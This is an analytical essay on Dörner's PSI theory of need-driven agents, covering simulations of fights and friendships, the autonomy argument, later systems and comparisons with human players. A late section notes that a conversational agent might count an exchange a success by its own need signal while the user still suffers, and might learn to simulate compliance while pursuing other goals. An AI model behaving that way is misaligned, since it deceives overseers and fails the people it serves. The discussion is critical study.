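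In Dörner's theory, the threshold varies with activation, which rises with the number and strength of the active motivators. A high threshold helps the agent concentrate and do its current task better. It also makes the agent stubborn, so it may miss a sudden opportunity, such as a sunflower, or fail to respond to an unexpected danger, such as a rockfall. Dörner and colleagues give no formula for the threshold, but they describe a highly activated agent as storming towards its goal without looking right or left. Desperate thirst would therefore make the agent hard to distract.

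The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the orienting reaction, since the activation caused by a shock should make the agent harder to interrupt. Perhaps the shock strengthens the certainty motive so much that it exceeds the raised threshold, or perhaps orienting bypasses the selector altogether. The published account does not resolve this.

Mikeda and Goertzel keep a variable threshold, which they call focus, in their design for conversational software that they have not yet fully built. Focus depends on the strength and urgency of the dominant goal, and it also sets how confident the agent must be before it asserts something. The design also blends a fast choice, which serves the most pressing need, with a slower comparison of candidate actions against all the goals. Urgency and arousal shift the blend towards the fast choice, while ambiguity and risk shift it towards the slow one.

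### Fights and friendships

Volkmer and Alsabah used their equations to study how needs affect social life. They put teams of ten agents on the map, with food appearing at random in a contested area between two home territories. One scenario had a single team. The other two had two teams, which began with a very low opinion of each other in one scenario and a moderately low opinion in the other. They ran each scenario nine times, using three sets of teams and three random seeds.

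In the single-team scenario, some runs began with exploration and others with agents attacking their own teammates. The rewards that Volkmer and Alsabah set by hand explain both openings almost completely. A successful attack earned 0.35 in competence, the highest competence reward for any plan, while exploring earned 0.25. The attackers had full certainty tanks and lacked only competence, so the equations favoured attacking. When certainty and competence have equally large gaps, exploring wins easily because it also earns 0.3 in certainty.

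A flaw in the equations also made the early attacks more likely. Attacking a teammate greatly reduces affiliation, but the agent multiplies that loss by its current need for affiliation. When the tank is full, the need is zero, so the loss drops out of the calculation. According to Volkmer and Alsabah, the agents soon realised that violence backfires. A simpler explanation is that the first attack lowered affiliation and created a need, so the loss began to count. Mikeda and Goertzel's scoring rule might avoid this flaw, since it lets strong objections to an action reduce its score without first multiplying them by a current need. However, each objection lowers the score for only one goal, so vetoing an action requires an objection under every goal it serves.

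After the early fights, the agents mostly exchanged information, and the team broke up into pairs of friends. Two friends would talk near a source of food until one got hungry, eat, and start talking again. If the food nearby ran out, they separated. No reward was specifically for forming pairs, so the designers' choices explain this result less than they explain the attacks. The pairs seem to come from a feedback loop. Every agent keeps an opinion of each agent it knows, from −1 to 1. Friendly contact raises that opinion by 0.1, and it provides more affiliation the higher the opinion already is. Without contact, an opinion of 0.75 decays to about 0.06 over 5,000 steps. A small early preference can therefore grow into an exclusive friendship.

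When a pair rejected a third agent that tried to join them, the third agent lost affiliation, certainty and competence. After enough rejections, it sometimes attacked. Volkmer and Alsabah interpret this as a mixture of frustration and envy. In the equations, the behavior requires only a growing gap in competence and an attack plan that is expected to fill it.

When a second team was present, most of the aggression turned against it. The reward functions explain why. They change the certainty and affiliation that an attack brings according to the attacker's opinion of its victim:

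| Attacker's opinion of the victim | Competence | Certainty | Affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate (0.75) | +0.350 | −0.148 | −0.438 |
| Moderately disliked outsider (−0.5) | +0.350 | +0.044 | −0.125 |
| Strongly disliked outsider (−0.9) | +0.350 | +0.255 | −0.025 |

For an agent with equal gaps in all three needs, a successful attack is worth about −0.24, 0.27 or 0.58 times the gap, depending on the victim. Attacking an enemy raises certainty because it confirms the attacker's low opinion. Volkmer and Alsabah say that they chose these functions by intuition and that psychological research does not directly support them. The preference for attacking outsiders was therefore largely built into the rewards. They were surprised by how little fighting there was. Only a handful of agents took part, and pairs from opposing teams usually lived side by side without interfering with one another.

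Some agents made friends across the divide, in four of the nine runs with strong hostility and in every run with moderate hostility. Typically, a lonely agent whose other needs were fairly well satisfied met an outsider when nobody else was in sight. Nobody had scripted these friendships, but the rewards for exchanging information made them possible. An exchange with a strongly disliked outsider brings only 0.02 in affiliation, compared with 0.10 for a moderately disliked one, but each exchange improves the relationship and makes the next more rewarding.

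Forgetting also helped. A hostile opinion of −0.9 fades to −0.5 after about 730 steps without contact, so the severe scenario gradually turns into the moderate one for agents that avoid each other. Volkmer and Alsabah suggest that this fading could be read as a softening of the boundaries between the teams, but in the model it happens automatically, without reconciliation.

They also found that teammates became closer when there was a second team, and they attribute this to movement. Agents had to travel more to find food and avoid enemies, which broke up the pairs and brought them into contact with more of their own team. But the second team also added ten agents looking for food, and cohesion rose even when hostility was only moderate, so crowding alone might have been enough. A scenario with a second team that nobody disliked would help separate the effects of crowding and hostility, but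 the study did not include one.

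## How well built-in needs explain an agent's goals and human behaviour

The fights and friendships in Volkmer and Alsabah's simulation depended heavily on rewards that its designers set by hand. PSI theory as a whole invites the same doubt, since somebody also built the thirst into the steam engine. Dörner and colleagues nevertheless consider Ψ undoubtedly autonomous, because it runs its own life without anyone looking after it. Their reasons amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

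1. To keep going, an agent has to hold certain variables, such as its stored water, within bounds.
2. When one of these variables leaves its set point, the deviation moves the agent to act.
3. The agent learns from experience which situations correct the deviation.
4. Its particular goals therefore arise from its own demands, and nobody hands them to it.

They connect this to Aristotle, who held that the soul shapes a living thing's behaviour into directed striving, and they write that Ψ has a soul in that sense.

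The argument works best for specific goals. No programmer told Ψ to head for the hazel wood when thirsty, and the same needs can lead to very different aims in different surroundings. Elkady (2006), in the Bamberg dissertation *The Simulation of Action Strategies of Different Personalities*, describes a simulation of simplified agents called Psi-mice. They had no drive to attack and an inbuilt reluctance to bite each other. They seldom attacked where food and water were plentiful, but became very aggressive where these were scarce, partly because successful attacks satisfied their need for competence.

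### Who chooses the needs

An agent's goals can be its own even if its needs came from elsewhere. Ψ's designers chose its needs, set points and weights, and Ψ can't decide to stop needing water. People don't choose the hunger that evolution gave them either, but we still regard their plans for dinner as their own.

The learning mechanism would work with any variable. If a designer gave the engine a tank that filled whenever it saw a conifer, the engine would learn to seek conifers and find routes to them, just as it does with puddles. Water is different because the engine stops without it. The first premise therefore applies well to water, fuel and physical integrity, but less well to certainty, competence and affiliation, which the agent could survive without, though with difficulty.

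The program's best-known task, the island game, shows that a designer may still have to build in goals beyond the basic needs. Human players steer the robot and collect "nucleotides" or "nuggets", which are fictional lumps of fuel. In the experiment reported in *PSI plays "island"* (Detje, 1999), players earned money for each one. The agent in Elkady's simulations instead had a separate built-in motive for collecting them, which in some runs had the same weight as hunger and thirst. PSI theory would presumably trace a player's interest in nucleotides to competence, or to a learned use for money, but the program does not model this step. It therefore does not explain how someone with a few basic needs comes to want what an experimenter asks for.

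### The refrigerator

A refrigerator also has a set point and acts when its temperature deviates from it. Dörner and colleagues raise this example themselves but decline to discuss whether a refrigerator is alive. They say that anyone who keeps elaborating a control loop will eventually arrive at systems that are hard not to call "alive", and they cite other works for the demonstration.

The reply doesn't identify which elaboration makes the difference, but their own theory suggests two candidates. One is learning, though it can't be enough by itself. An ordinary refrigerator satisfies the second premise but not the third, because it has one fixed response to warmth and can't learn a new way to get cold. But a heating system that learned when to switch itself on would satisfy the third premise too, and few people would call it alive.

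The refrigerator and the steam engine also differ in what the regulated variable is for. A refrigerator keeps milk cold for its owner, and warm milk does the refrigerator no harm. The steam engine regulates the water it needs to move, so its demands are in a reasonable sense its own, whether or not it is alive. This distinction also limits the argument, because a need for nucleotides is more like the refrigerator's need for cold.

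### Satisfying a signal

The agent learns which actions change the need signal, although the third premise assumes it learns which actions correct the deviation itself. For water, the same actions usually do both. But an agent can keep its certainty signal up by looking away from whatever would lower it, without correcting the deviation.

An agent can even satisfy its need for affiliation without gaining a real social partner. Elkady describes an experiment in which Detje put an object called "Teddy" on the island as a stand-in for social partners. If the agent kissed Teddy, Teddy sent legitimacy signals that completely satisfied the need, and the memory of Teddy became worth keeping. If the agent hammered Teddy, the need grew a little.

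An agent can satisfy its need for certainty or affiliation in useless ways. People do similar things, so this may count in the theory's favour as psychology, but it is a problem for anyone who wants built-in needs to guarantee that an agent's goals are good for it. Bodily needs have a partial safeguard, since an engine with a faulty water gauge will eventually stop. An agent may never discover that it has met its need for certainty or affiliation in a useless way.

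### An agent that cannot examine itself

Ψ prints remarks in the first person, but Dörner and colleagues warn readers not to take the "I" seriously, because the agent can't make itself an object of its own attention. It can compare routes to water, but it can't assess whether it has been drinking too often or whether its fear of a place is reasonable.

They conclude that Ψ cannot have some emotions, including pride, jealousy and grief. To grieve, Ψ would have to look back over its life, recognise that something had helped satisfy many of its needs, and understand that this thing never would again. The program can become depressed after repeated failure, but it can't have that thought. They also hesitate to call its planning "thinking" in the full human sense, because it never examines and changes its own strategies. They write that they know how to add self-reflection, but the 2001 version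 doesn't have it.

The agent is autonomous in a modest sense, in that it decides without instructions when to look for water and how to reach it. A person can also disapprove of a craving and try to get rid of it, which many people would consider an important part of having one's own goals.

### What later systems kept

MicroPsi is the most direct successor to PSI. Bach (2015) reports in *MicroPsi* that the first version, developed from 2003 to 2007, ran agents that explored virtual worlds and also controlled robots. The second version, begun in 2012, is a new simulation framework adapted for representing knowledge. Bach's agents keep PSI's three informational needs and add honour. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) formalised part of Dörner's theory as a working model that generates emotions, and applied it in video games.

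The more recent papers are proposals. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, from 2025, makes "core directives" one of five pillars of a general intelligence and reports no implemented system. It claims that two systems with identical experiences but different directives would end up organising their knowledge differently, which fits PSI theory well. Ψ's memory should behave this way, since it strengthens whatever came just before a change in demand. For example, a thirsty agent would remember its walks to a puddle, but one that needed only oil would forget most of them.

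Mikeda and Goertzel go furthest in changing the needs. Their 2026 design for conversational software replaces bodily needs with competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. Affinity is the quality of being with the user, and nurturing is care for them. Each need has a target band, so the software is supposed to restore a balance rather than, for example, maximize nurturing. They sketch two agents that use the same mechanisms but weight the needs differently. A meditation companion gives more weight to nurturing and affinity, and may decide that silence is the best response. A research assistant gives more weight to competence and uncertainty reduction.

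The meditation companion's design keeps the second and third premises but largely gives up the first. A steam engine stops without water, but the companion keeps running even if it fails to nurture anyone. Its needs are a designer's description of good conversation, modelled as a set of tanks. This may be a good way to build software, and it makes the reasons for an action easier to inspect, but the companion's goals are its own in a weaker sense than the engine's goal of finding water.

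Here too, the agent's signal of success can differ from the user's actual situation. The companion counts an exchange as a success when its estimate of its own needs improves, so an exchange with a polite user who still feels terrible could qualify. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge a related danger, that a system might learn to simulate compliance while pursuing something else. Their answer is to keep auditable records of its states and actions, which would help people notice the problem but wouldn't prevent it.

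### People and agents on the same island

The island game was made to test whether the theory describes human beings. Detje explains in *„Insel“* that a central requirement was that both people and the PSI program could play it unaided.

In the 2004 paper, Dörner and Starker compare 20 people, who each played for two hours, with 20 versions of the agent. They used eight measures, including the number of successful moves, breakdowns and nuggets found. They report a correlation of .88 between people and agents and conclude that the agents' behaviour matches people's well.

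Elkady's dissertation appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The 20 players were 15 women and 5 men with an average age of 23. Elkady analysed how each player behaved and then chose settings for the agent to imitate that person. Elkady also ran single groups of settings 20 times each. The "survival" group was meant to imitate four players who put the robot's safety first.

| Average per player or run | 20 people | Individual settings | Survival settings |
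|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 267 | 327 | 603 |
| Failed moves | 351 | 297 | 483 |
| Places visited | 64 | 70 | 74 |
| Breakdowns | 4.45 | 2.85 | 4.85 |
| Objects approached | 292 | 258 | 325 |
| Successful manipulations | 319 | 213 | 250 |
| Failed manipulations | 277 | 241 | 291 |
| Nuggets found | 82 | 81 | 64 |
| Correlation with the 20 people | – | .88 | .89 |

The survival settings produced 603 successful moves, while the four players they were meant to imitate averaged 230. Despite this poor match, the survival settings' correlation with the whole group is slightly higher than that of the 20 individually chosen settings, so the correlation is weak evidence of a close match.

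The figure of .88 is unimpressive whichever kind of correlation it is. Both works call it a canonical correlation, which weights two sets of measures so that they agree as closely as possible. With only 20 pairs and eight measures on each side, the weights can be adjusted so freely that random numbers would usually give a result above .9. The figure may instead be an ordinary correlation across the measures, which would be high largely because nearly everyone breaks down a few times and approaches hundreds of objects.

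On average, the agents with individual settings found almost exactly as many nuggets as the people did and visited a similar number of places, but they made a third fewer successful manipulations of objects.

Detje's earlier comparison found a similar pattern. In it, 29 people played for an hour and the program completed 19 runs of 300 cycles. People visited 31 of the 45 places on average and the agent 29. People collected 39 of the 80 nucleotides and the agent 42, although its results varied more. But people preferred to investigate what was in front of them, while the agent preferred to see what was elsewhere, so it changed location much more often and manipulated objects much less. Similar scores therefore came from different behaviour, which is a problem for a theory meant to explain that behaviour.

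Elkady also summarises a 1998 experiment by Bartl and Dörner with a different task, a simulated laboratory that makes electricity and heat from sugar-beet molasses. Players had to discover the effects of ten catalysts while avoiding contamination. The 19 people and 19 agents didn't differ significantly in their scores, and similar proportions of their actions were effective, but samples this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The most successful people did better than any agent. The proposed explanation is that people change how they think and plan, which the agent can't do because it lacks language and self-reflection.

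In all these comparisons, the agent is thirsty in the sense that its own water level drives its actions, but a person playing the game only looks after a thirsty robot. The experiments can show whether people manage a set of gauges roughly as the agent manages its needs, and perhaps whether uncertainty and failure affect them in similar ways. They can't show that hunger or thirst works in people as the theory describes.

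The results also provide surprisingly little support for the need for competence. The settings with the highest correlation, .92, gave competence a weight of 0.001, compared with 1 for hunger. If the agent can match people that well with almost no weight on competence, the match is no evidence that people have such a need.

Removing a need and comparing the results would be more revealing. Dörner and Starker instead kept the agent's needs and fixed its arousal and the precision of its thinking at a medium level. The altered agents found far fewer nuggets and broke down more often, which suggests that it helps an agent to adjust its style of thinking to its circumstances. According to Elkady, Dörner did vary a need in a 1997 simulation, where agents living in groups coped much better if they had a need for affiliation, because others helped them. That is a reason to build the need into agents,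 but it doesn't establish that people have it.

### Fitting and predicting

Dörner and colleagues describe three tests of their theory, each stricter than the last. The first is plausibility, and they admit that the first versions of Ψ were pitiful in this respect. The second is whether the agent can be adjusted to reproduce what a person did. They consider this useful but not decisive, since one can always suspect that the theory was adapted to existing data. The best test, in their view, is to predict human behaviour in detail, such as which errors people will make in a new world and how long they will keep blundering into dangerous places.

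Elkady's simulations belong to the second kind. Each imitation of a player used 14 settings, which could differ between players, to match eight results. Across the 20 players, that makes 280 settings for 160 results. The settings allowed less freedom than their number suggests, because many hardly varied and two of the 20 sets are identical. Elkady also adjusted how long the agent ran to suit the players' speed. In a separate search, Elkady tried more than a hundred combinations of values for the precision of the agent's thinking and recommended the 17 that gave results within the human range. Dörner and Starker use the word loosely when they write that they could "predict" human behaviour.

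Even so, the agent couldn't be made to fit everything. Elkady imitated two players individually, with one run each. One of them made 674 failed attempts to manipulate objects, and the tuned agent made only 281. The other found 64 nuggets, and the agent found 104. These misses suggest that the program does constrain behaviour, so the theory could in principle be wrong about someone. They also cast doubt on Elkady's conclusion that it can simulate individuals. (The dissertation prints the same settings for both players, although its text describes different ones, so one of the tables is presumably a mistake.)

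The 1998 laboratory experiment comes closer to the authors' standard. Its agents differed because the researchers randomly varied their starting settings within a range, mainly memory capacity and depth of planning, instead of copying particular people. A stronger test would be easy to arrange with data like Elkady's, which cover 40 players. Researchers could choose the settings using half of the players and predict the results of the other half, or fit the agent to each person's first hour of play and predict the second hour.

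The firefighting study by Güss and colleagues, with its single transcript, offers predictions without a test. Three of them come from PSI theory:

- People with a strong need for certainty will tend to have a strong need for competence.
- When both needs are high, people may keep checking the background for trouble.
- As both needs grow, people become more aroused and think less precisely, so they overlook side effects and long-term consequences.

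The second is hard to refute because it is only a claim that such checking can happen. The third is more useful, especially alongside the same paper's prediction, derived from Maslow, that people with a strong need for safety will collect more detailed information. Safety in Maslow's sense includes wanting a predictable world, so it overlaps with Dörner's need for certainty. Researchers could measure these needs before the game starts, then record how much information people gather as the fires spread and whether they notice what their commands do elsewhere on the map.
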